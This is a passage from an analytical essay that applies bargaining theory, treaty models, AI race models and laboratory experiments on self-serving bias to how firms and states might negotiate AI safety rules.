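3. Both parties are risk-neutral.
4. Either can walk away if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose from taking part.
5. No outsider puts in money.

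Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a deal in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. A mediator could replace any procedure by asking each party in confidence for its true value and then playing the strategy that party would have used. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no mediator could get honest answers, make every worthwhile deal and keep both parties willing to take part.

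Suppose B's loss from the rule and A's gain are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute about 1.67 units per negotiation. Those deals would produce the same average gain per negotiation, so the subsidy would use up the whole benefit.

The best procedure the parties can use by themselves is simple. Each names a price, and if A offers at least as much as B asks, they settle halfway between. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which B asks for two-thirds of its loss plus 2.5, while A offers two-thirds of its gain plus about 0.83. If B would lose 4 and A would gain 6, B asks for 5.17 and A offers 4.83, so they make no deal and miss a joint gain of 2. They reach a deal only when A's gain exceeds B's loss by at least 2.5. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary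 procedure gives a higher total gain on average.

In this example, the parties miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

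Rough knowledge of each other's stakes can remove the problem. If everyone knows that B would lose at most 4 and that A would gain at least 5, a payment of 4.5 suits both and neither has to reveal anything more. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception in which the ranges overlap. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Negotiators therefore need only know enough to be confident that a deal is worth making at a particular price.

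*Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions two other ways around the theorem. Trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and if the expected gains are large, an outsider who knows neither value can make efficient trade possible by covering any shortfall between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. The large-market result offers little help with AI standards because few companies train frontier models, and if a rule has to bind all of them, A can't go to another seller when B asks too much. A government that wanted the rule could act as the outsider and cover the shortfall with public money.

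The incentive to misstate one's value can also disappear when the parties don't know which side of the deal they will be on. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give an example in which two people each own half of an object. Each reports what the whole object is worth to them, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of the value they reported. If you exaggerate, you may have to buy at an inflated price. If you report too little, you may have to sell something you want to keep. These risks cancel exactly, so each person does best by reporting truthfully, and the object always goes to the person who values it more.

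Two developers that had founded a testing laboratory together could use the same method if one of them had to take it over. If the laboratory was worth 9 to the first and 6 to the second, the first would keep it and pay the second 3, which is what the second's half was worth to it. The method works only while either developer might still turn out to be the buyer. Once everyone knows which developer wants the laboratory more, that developer has an incentive to understate what it is worth.

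### Optimism on both sides

Parties can also disagree about the odds without hiding anything. If each firm expects to lead, this mutual optimism makes them more likely to accept a rule that favours the leader, at least until one of them learns it was wrong.

Not knowing one's stake can block agreement when the parties have to divide a gain. Suppose a rule will produce 10 units and two firms are arguing over how to share them, perhaps by deciding who may run the tests and who has to pay. If they can't agree, each will spend 1 unit lobbying the government, and the winner will take all 10. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects a net gain of 6 from lobbying and won't settle for less. Their demands add up to 12, which is more than the 10 available, so they lobby.

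Firms can have quite unequal odds of winning and still settle if they agree on what those odds are. If both firms agreed that A had a 70 per cent chance, A would want at least 6 units and B at least 2, which leaves 2 to share. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair whatever favours oneself, makes their views diverge.

A company's confidence that it will lead can therefore make it willing to negotiate and then keep it from settling. For example, two companies that both expect to lead may readily accept outside testing in principle, then spend years arguing over whose methods to use.

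### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* shows how long such an argument could last. Two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and they begin to cooperate only when one gives in. This is called a war of attrition, because each side accepts the losses from delay in the hope that the other will concede first.

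Suppose two governments want a joint testing regime, and each wants its own test methods to become the standard. Each loses 5 a year until they agree. After that, the government whose methods are chosen gets 1 a year and the other gets 0. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, an extra 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. A government loses 5 by waiting another year, so holding out makes sense only if it expects the other side to concede at a rate of at least 0.5 a year, since 0.5 times 10 is 5.

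In equilibrium each government concedes at exactly this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. With two governments that might concede, the average delay is one year. Fearon's general formula for it is

t = d / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

where d is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. If r falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the prize doubles to 20 and the average delay becomes two years. At 2 per cent it becomes five. The more the governments care about the future, the longer they fight over the terms.

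Once they have a deal, however, caring about the future helps them keep it. Suppose a state that cheats gains 3 a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good and both lose 0.2 a year. If cooperation gives each of them 0.5 a year and they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, neither will cheat if the other would notice within about two and a half years. At 20 per cent, the limit falls to about 15 months. At 10 per cent, a state that gained nothing from the deal would cheat unless the other could catch it within about eight months. A government that holds out for the best possible terms may therefore get a deal that the other side won't keep.

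One year is the longest average delay that Fearon's model produces with these numbers, and in other equilibria the states settle sooner. Real negotiators can also often compromise, and standard bargaining models that allow compromise offers predict immediate agreement if each side knows exactly what a deal is worth to the other. But when each state alone knows how much it loses by waiting, Fearon finds that delay can occur even with compromise offers, because a state that loses little can show this only by holding out.

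Fearon illustrates his argument with trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also suggests that optimism about outlasting the other side kept the early Cold War arms race going. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output".

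These cases fit the theory, but they don't test its most surprising prediction, that patient states take longer to agree. Fearon admits that how much a government values the future is very hard to measure, so he uses the expected length of the agreement as a rough substitute. Governments often settle quickly when they need to cooperate only briefly, for example to support a currency, while territorial disputes can last for decades. But territorial disputes differ from currency interventions in many other ways.

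Looking only at talks that took place can also mislead. States that expect nobody to keep an agreement have no reason to fight over its terms, so they may not negotiate at all, or may quickly sign something vague. An easy agreement on AI safety could therefore mean that the parties' interests coincide or that none of them expects the agreement to be binding.

Fearon's argument can be reconciled with Brennan and Buchanan's claim that durable rules are easier to agree on because people can't foresee whom they will favour. Suppose a clause in a safety standard favours A by 1 unit a year. If everyone expects that to continue, the clause is worth 10 units to A over ten years and 20 over twenty, ignoring discounting, so a longer rule gives the parties more to fight about. But if companies overtake one another so often that A's expected advantage halves every year, the clause is worth less than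 2 units to A however long the rule lasts. In the later years, the clause is no longer expected to favour anyone in particular, while the general benefits of the rule continue.

A longer-lasting rule is therefore easier to agree on if it extends beyond the point where the parties can predict their positions, and harder if they can already see who will benefit throughout. A clause that favours large data centres may help the same company for decades, but one that favours whoever has the best model this year probably won't.

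A party can also hold out too long and find that the others have gone ahead without it. During the negotiations over the Single European Act of 1986, which opened up the European Community's internal market, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. Fearon thinks the risk of exclusion makes states less willing to wait, unless the agreement can't work without them. The United States and China would both be hard to leave out of an agreement on frontier AI, so this risk would put less pressure on them to agree quickly.

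### Deals that leave one side weaker

In the two-firm example, the no-agreement outcome stayed at zero. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) considers deals that change what the parties can fall back on. A country that closed its own frontier AI programme to rely on a partner's models under shared safety rules would be worse off if the arrangement later collapsed than if it had never joined. The partner could use this to demand better terms.

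In Urpelainen's model, two states can choose shallow cooperation, which is easy to reverse, or deep cooperation, which produces more but is hard to leave. Some states are vulnerable, meaning that deep cooperation badly damages their fallback position. Each state knows whether it is vulnerable but not whether the other is. After cooperating, they bargain again over the gains, and each gets its fallback payoff plus half of whatever is left.

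Suppose shallow cooperation produces 1 unit in total and deep cooperation produces 2. If deep cooperation breaks down, a vulnerable state gets −4 and a strong state gets −1. When two states of the same kind cooperate deeply, each gets 1. But when a strong state and a vulnerable state cooperate deeply, the strong state gets 2.5 and the vulnerable state gets −0.5.

If everyone knew who was vulnerable, the strong state could pay the vulnerable state 0.5 in advance and still keep 2. When vulnerability is private, a strong state always does better by claiming to be vulnerable. If the other state is vulnerable, the lie saves the strong state the 0.5 it would have paid. If the other state is strong and honest, the liar receives 0.5. Since nobody can believe such claims, a strong and a vulnerable state can't cooperate deeply based on what they tell each other.

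Complete silence may work better. Suppose only one state in four is strong. A vulnerable state that knows nothing about its partner has a three-in-four chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-four chance of losing 0.5, so it expects to gain about 0.6 and may accept deep cooperation without compensation. A forum where states describe their positions would not improve on this, because strong states would answer honestly only if unequal pairs settled for shallow cooperation. But if nine states in ten are strong, an equally uninformed vulnerable state expects to lose 0.35 and refuses. The forum then helps, because two vulnerable states can find each other and cooperate deeply.

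Urpelainen connects the model to a failed European fighter aircraft project of 1983 to 1985. West Germany wanted an equal partnership, but France wouldn't agree to one without a substantial side payment, partly because it feared that German companies would learn enough from the project to compete with France for exports. France had to judge how strong West Germany would be if they later stopped cooperating, and West Germany could not easily reassure it. A country asked to share its methods for testing AI models might have a similar worry, since some of the same knowledge helps to build the models.

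A state could try to prove its vulnerability by doing something too burdensome for a strong state to copy. Urpelainen doubts that many such signals exist, because strong states usually find policy changes easier. The parties could also let an international organisation run the arrangement so that neither could renegotiate it. This may work for a shared fund, but it is less useful when each government has to change and enforce its own laws. Powerful states can also pressure the organisation behind the scenes.

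### Choosing what to know

Parties also have some control over what they learn and when. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, in which the parties make these choices before talks begin. The parties are AI agents, which might one day negotiate for companies or national AI projects. They might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, for example by letting the other side inspect the program that will make their decisions.

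Before bargaining, each agent can commit to some demand or way of deciding, learn or avoid learning what the other has committed to, or spend more time preparing. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's final program. If one agent has committed to taking at least half of the gains and the other at least 70 per cent, they can't agree, and each gets its no-agreement outcome. They can avoid this with conditional commitments. An agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, but otherwise accept half.

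An agent may also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose Alice is still working out a fair and flexible program. Bob could immediately commit to demanding 70 per cent, hoping that Alice will learn of it and adapt. If she makes sure she can't learn of his commitment until she has made her own, Bob gains nothing by moving early. But he may have avoided learning about her commitment for the same reason, and they may discover too late that their demands clash.

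DiGiovanni offers this as a sketch and doesn't estimate how often such clashes would happen. He assumes two agents with completely credible commitments and no private information. Human negotiators can make similar commitments, though less reliably. A legislature might fix the minimum terms of an AI treaty before talks start, so that its diplomats can't accept less. If the other country's legislature does the same without knowing those terms, the talks may fail even though both countries would have accepted a compromise. Ignorance of each other's demands makes deadlock more likely and, unlike the ignorance in Hirshleifer's example, gives the parties no insurance.

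## Models in which parties learn where they stand: environmental treaties and AI races

Countries negotiating over pollution can sign a treaty before scientists know whom the pollution harms most, or wait until they do. Economists began to model this choice in the 1990s. They mostly had climate change in mind, but their models also apply to parts of AI safety, since one country's precautions against a dangerous AI system protect countries that took none.

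No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. Economists therefore look for self-enforcing agreements, which no member wants to leave. In the standard model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the pollution cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes only its own. A group of members is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Large groups are hard to hold together because an outsider benefits from the members' cuts without having to match them.

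Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that similar countries cooperate more easily, and that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them than afterwards. Talks should therefore start early, and better science may even do harm. Their model has three countries with the same prospects before they learn and different benefits afterwards, while the total benefit stays the same. As Kolstad and Ulph (2008) summarize the result in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, all three countries join if they make all their decisions before they learn, but at most two join if they learn first.

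### A treaty among three countries

Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a 2010 paper with the same main title as Na and Shin's, extended the model to any number of countries. In their version, a country's payoff is

b × (everyone's cuts) − ½ × (its own cut)²

where b is what the country gains from each unit that anyone cuts. A country outside the treaty cuts b units. A member cuts the sum of all the members' b's, because it also counts what its cuts are worth to the others.

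Suppose b will be 1 for one country, 2 for another and 3 for the third, and nobody knows which country will get which value. Each then acts as if its own b were 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18, compared with 10 if there is no treaty. A country that left would also expect 18, since the other two would still cut 4 units each. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins, and without that assumption even this treaty would be unstable.

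Once the countries know their benefits, their payoffs look very different.

| Benefit per unit (b) | No treaty | All three join | Leaves while the others cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country with the smallest benefit would have to cut as much as the others and gain nothing, so it leaves. No pair of countries is stable in this example either, so all three end up alone, and their combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

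A side payment can keep all three countries in the treaty. If the country with the largest benefit paid the one with the smallest between 10.5 and 13.5, neither would want to leave. This is possible because the three countries' payoffs from leaving add up to 51, which is less than the 54 they share by staying.

The countries could also join before they learn and choose their cuts afterwards, which economists call partial learning. This makes the treaty slightly more stable, because a member expects a payoff of 18 and a country that stays out expects 17. But one of the three will later learn that its payoff is 0, compared with 5.5 without a treaty. In the model, it can't leave at that point, so the treaty is self-enforcing only at signing.

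None of these cases covers a country that partly knows its own benefit, but the same numbers can be used to work out how much a country could know and still join. Suppose a forecast identifies one country as the most likely to have the smallest benefit, with its other two possible outcomes equally likely. If that country expects the other two countries to continue without it, it joins only if its chance of having the smallest benefit is below about 39 per cent, which is barely above the 33 per cent it would face with no forecast. If the treaty would lapse without it, it joins as long as that chance is below about 73 per cent. An agreement on frontier AI that couldn't work without both the United States and China would be closer to the second case, so rough knowledge of who would gain might do it less harm.

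### When learning helps

The economist Richard Cooper argued in 1989 that countries agree to solve a common problem only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty about it. Kolstad and Ulph contrast his view with Young's. Politicians have sometimes talked as if Cooper were right. In 2001, George W. Bush gave incomplete scientific knowledge as one reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, though this may have been an excuse.

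Kolstad and Ulph also point out that Na and Shin get full cooperation only because their model has three countries. With this kind of payoff, no more than three will join. Finus and Pintassilgo confirm that three countries join if they haven't learned their benefits, however many countries there are. If there are ten identical countries, a treaty among three produces only about 12 per cent of the gain from a treaty among all ten. Once four or more countries know their benefits, only the two with the largest benefits cooperate. Waiting therefore still does harm, but even a treaty signed early achieves little.

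Countries may instead be unsure how large a benefit they will all share. Suppose three countries will have the same b, either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If they must act before they learn b, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. If they learn b first, each cuts 3 or 9 units, and the average payoff rises to 22.5. Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning always helps in this case, because the countries can match their cuts to the benefit and what they learn gives them no reason to disagree.

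Kolstad and Ulph studied the same kind of shared uncertainty and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a country either pollutes, which is worth 1 to it, or stops completely. Suppose there are 20 countries, and each unit of pollution does either 0.12 or 0.52 of damage to every country, with equal probability. Stopping makes sense for a treaty's members only if the number of members times this damage is at least 1. A stable treaty has just enough members to meet this condition, so each member knows the others would go back to polluting if it left.

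Nine countries join the treaty if they learn that the damage is low, but only two join if they learn that it is high. If they never find out, they base their decision on the average of 0.32, and four join.

| When countries learn the damage | Members | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 21.6 |
| Before joining | 9 or 2 | 15.7 |
| After joining, before acting | 2 | 9.4 |

When countries learn how severe the damage will be before deciding whether to join, more of them join on average, but most join when the problem is mild. Learning after joining but before acting gives the worst outcome in this model, because only two countries join, and they act only if the damage turns out to be high. Kolstad and Ulph find that learning generally lowers total welfare, though not for all parameter values.

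The two results differ because countries in Finus and Pintassilgo's model can adjust how much they cut emissions, and the size of their treaty doesn't depend on the damage, while countries in Kolstad and Ulph's model face an all-or-nothing choice. AI rules include both kinds of measure. Testing requirements are closer to the adjustable kind, since governments can change them as they learn more about a danger, and a ban on publishing model weights is closer to all-or-nothing.

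Uncertainty about costs changes the result again. Finus and Pintassilgo consider countries that benefit equally from cuts but don't know which of them can make cuts cheaply. Without side payments, they do best if they join first and learn their costs before choosing their cuts, because those with low costs can then do more. Learning before joining is worse than never learning if there are three to seven countries, and better if there are eight or more. With side payments, learning is always better than not learning. AI negotiators are often least sure about compliance costs, so these results are an argument for agreeing early on a common aim and setting each party's duties later.

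### Differences as an asset

With side payments, differences between countries can even help. In the three-country example without a treaty, the country with the largest benefit makes expensive cuts while the country with the smallest leaves cheap ones undone. A treaty lets the first country pay the second to cut more. The more the members differ, the more they save this way, and outsiders get no share of the saving. Finus and Pintassilgo find that, with side payments and nine or more countries, treaties among countries that know their benefits have more than three members. With ten or more countries, learning first produces a higher total payoff than never learning.

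More detailed models have also weakened the case for early talks. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) drew much more positive conclusions about learning than those from the simple models, using a climate model with side payments and realistic differences between world regions. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to more countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

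In these models, countries can't change the odds of harm, but Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, let countries' pollution affect the chance of a sudden rise in damage. They found that this may increase participation in agreements, and that full cooperation is possible only with this kind of uncertainty. AI developers are in a similar position if their carelessness makes an accident more likely.

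Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, note that Fernandez and Rodrik had reached the opposite conclusion about uncertainty over who will gain. The two results are compatible because the parties face different odds. In the earlier five-firm vote, two firms already knew they would win, which left the others with worse odds than average. In the treaty model, every country has the same odds, so each expects an equal share of a positive total. Partial knowledge can therefore do more harm when only some of the parties have it.

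The countries in these models also agree on the odds. Finus and Pintassilgo mention 1988 research by Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett on governments that coordinate economic policy while believing in different models of the economy. Such governments can end up worse off than if they had not coordinated. Governments that disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is might have the same problem, which a treaty model with shared beliefs leaves out.

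Most of this work assumes that countries are indifferent to risk. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, dropped that assumption from Kolstad and Ulph's model and found that if countries dislike risk strongly enough, learning before they join usually becomes the best arrangement. Forethought argues instead that risk-averse powers should sign early, because the powers it considers face opposite risks and can insure each other. The countries in this model can't do that, since they all suffer high damage together or all escape it.

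### What rivals know in an AI race

Without a climate treaty, countries do too little about climate change. States in an AI race may also cut corners on safety to get ahead, and how far they go depends partly on what they know about each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat that model as a special case of their own.

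Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's version, the state with the higher performance is certain to win, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the technology works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

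A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 after a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, the state gets 1 minus "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the state minds losing.

Suppose enmity is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, and both states know that one of them is 0.2 ahead in capability. The laggard is willing to give up safety altogether, because a disaster would be no worse for it than losing. To stay in front, the leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4.

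If each state knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at its capability divided by (1 + enmity), capped at 1. A highly capable state can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Weak states take more risks, but a weak state wins only against an even weaker one.

Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and enmity is 1. The chance of disaster then rises with each increase in what the states know.

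| What each state knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Its own capability | about 8% |
| Both capabilities | about 23% |

In this model, a state that knows nothing stays fully safe, because it would lose more by giving up a little safety than it would gain from a slightly better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat such complete ignorance as a lower limit, since real states know something about what they can build.

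They also allow for luck. The state with the better performance is no longer certain to win, and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its advantage in performance and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. If m is 5, the same lead gives 73 per cent, and if m is 20, it gives 98 per cent.

Public information can make the race safer or more dangerous. States have less reason to cut corners if they discover a wide gap between them, and more if they discover they are nearly level. The second effect is stronger when small leads usually decide the race, so it is then safer for states to keep their capabilities private, but when luck matters more it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the safer option changes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a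 77 per cent chance of winning. It is always at least as safe for states not to know even their own capabilities as for each to know only its own.

They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure and can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to do, and the race became more decisive. By the same logic, an AI disclosure rule that made an early race safer could make its last stage more dangerous.

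The historical cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the model fit it unevenly. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States hurried its programme and launched one four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases are consistent with the claim that public knowledge is dangerous when rivals are close.

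The missile race is a less convincing example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, greatly exaggerated his country's missile production, and the American air force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to this mistaken belief. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

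The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster. Each state's caution still puts it at a disadvantage in the race, but its rival now shares the benefit. Suppose neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and each state's safety counts equally towards the overall risk. A state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety mattered now chooses 0.4. This version may describe AI better than the original model, since a developer's system can cause serious harm without being the most advanced.

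### Adding a safety rule to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, but their model can be used to calculate what happens if a simple negotiation ends without one. Suppose enmity is 1, m is 10, and one state is 0.5 ahead in capability. If both states know this and there is no rule, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.49 and the laggard about 0.13. The chance of disaster is then about 58 per cent. A rule that made both states fully safe would remove this danger.

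| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expects | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Laggard expects | 0.026 | 0.007 |

The laggard refuses the rule because cutting corners was its only real hope of winning, and under it the laggard would almost certainly lose. The leader could win its consent by paying it about 0.02, a tiny part of the leader's gain.

A little doubt about who is ahead would also be enough for the states to accept the rule. Suppose they have to decide on it before they know which of them is ahead, but will find out before the race begins. A state then accepts the rule unless it is more than about 97 per cent sure that it will be the laggard, because it would gain a great deal if it turned out to be ahead and lose very little if it turned out to be behind.

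If the states are slightly less averse to losing, even certainty about who is ahead does not prevent agreement. When enmity is 0.9, losing without a disaster is worth a tenth as much as winning. A state that knows it is behind then expects a payoff of about 0.11 with the rule and 0.08 without it, so it accepts the rule. In this example, known stakes prevent agreement only between rivals who consider the other side's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

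This result depends on both states obeying the rule and on a disaster harming them equally. If the laggard could cheat without the leader noticing, it would have a strong incentive to sign and then break the rule. The leader would expect this and might refuse a rule that would otherwise give it almost everything it wanted.

### When both developers want the rule

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which two companies know exactly where they stand and both still gain from regulation. One company builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can invest in safety, which raises the revenue they share. The cost rises with the square of the investment, so two moderate investments cost less than a single large one.

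In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company gets half of the revenue. Without a rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the developer can now invest nothing because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the revenue is split, as long as both companies get a share.

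| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

The third rule doubles safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. The companies couldn't get this result from a promise alone, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the developer would end up with less than if there had been no deal. The rule guarantees each company that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

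Both companies can see that the third rule is better for them than no rule, so no veil of uncertainty is necessary here. But the regulator sets the rule. If the companies had to negotiate it, the developer would prefer the fourth rule, which produces the same level of safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Both would want regulation but disagree about whom it should cover.

Uncertainty might help them at that point. A company that didn't know whether it would be the developer or the specialist would expect 0.25 under the third rule and about 0.21 under the fourth, so it would choose the third. But most AI companies know which they are. In the full model, the companies bargain over how to split the revenue after the regulator announces the rule, so the specialist could limit the damage from the fourth rule by holding out for more than half.

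## Laboratory experiments on bargaining before and after roles are known

Experiments suggest that self-serving bias often leads people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, whereas treaty models usually assume that governments draw the same ones. The bias could affect negotiators of AI safety standards who only partly know their stakes, if a strong guess about which side they are on is enough to make them interpret the evidence in that side's favor.

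In an early experiment, David Messick and Keith Sentis told participants that they and another person had done the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10, and that the 7-hour worker had been paid 25 dollars. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that participants told they had worked 10 hours thought they deserved 35.24 dollars on average, while those told they had worked 7 hours thought 30.29 dollars was fair for the other person. Equal hourly pay would give the 10-hour worker 35.71 dollars, and equal total pay would give 25. Both principles are defensible, and participants leaned towards the one that favoured them.

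Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* gives a similar example with 20 chips, each worth 5 dollars to one person and 20 dollars to the other. The first person might propose keeping 16 chips, so that both end up with 80 dollars. The second might reply that taking all 20 would produce 400 dollars, the largest possible total. They can still make a deal if the first person thinks it fair to give at least as many chips as the second thinks it fair to accept as a minimum.

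### One lawsuit, read in two orders

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, tested whether this bias depends on when people learn which side they are on. Participants bargained in pairs over a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from the driver of a car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them, so private information about the facts could not explain a failure to agree.

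*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rest of the design. The driver started with 10 real dollars, each standing for $10,000 in the lawsuit. The pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment to the motorcyclist. Every five minutes both submitted sealed offers, and if these overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. After six failed rounds they had to accept a judge's ruling, by which point each had spent $25,000 on fees. The judge had already awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the participants didn't know this.

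Before bargaining, participants guessed the judge's award and named the settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, while the others learned it only after reading it all and writing down both judgments.

In experiments by Babcock and colleagues, pairs bargained over a legal case between a motorcyclist and a driver. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of pairs who learned them late. Motorcyclists who knew their role early predicted awards almost twice as large as drivers did. Babcock and colleagues report no self-serving bias in the late group.

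Earlier experiments had found that pairs with very different predictions settled less often. But the predictions might not have been the cause, because stubborn people might both make one-sided predictions and refuse to compromise. In this experiment, the researchers decided who learned their role early, so stubbornness can't easily explain the difference between the groups. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for differences in perception.

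Their proposed explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If two AI developers read the same report on an accident involving an open-weight model, the one that publishes its weights might dwell on the user's recklessness, and the one that sells access on the missing safeguards. Their views might have stayed closer if both had written down what the report implied for a safety rule before choosing their business models.

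### A smaller effect the second time

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, participants who knew their role before reading settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller than in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the new data, and it mostly favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful, and argued that the small effect size explained the Bayesian result.

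These conclusions are compatible. The original difference was 22 percentage points. Suppose a new experiment found a difference of 6 points. Because 6 is closer to zero than to 22, a test that compares only those two values could favour zero even if the true effect were 6. An effect of that size would still matter to a court system with thousands of cases, but it would be a much weaker reason to expect half a dozen AI companies to agree just because they started talking early.

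Hippel and Hoeppner also found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing their role. This supports the original explanation but leaves some doubt about cause and effect. In the 1995 experiment, participants bargained first and then rated how important 16 arguments, eight for each side, would be to a judge. A failed negotiation could therefore have made their ratings more self-serving. If the replication kept that order, it has the same weakness.

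### Listing one's own weaknesses

Roles cannot be hidden from people who already know them, so in *Creating Convergence* Babcock and colleagues tried to reduce the bias afterwards. They gave the same lawsuit to 98 MBA students at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. Everyone learned their role before reading the case. Half of the pairs then read a short note explaining that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case, and each participant in those pairs had to list those in their own.

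| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |

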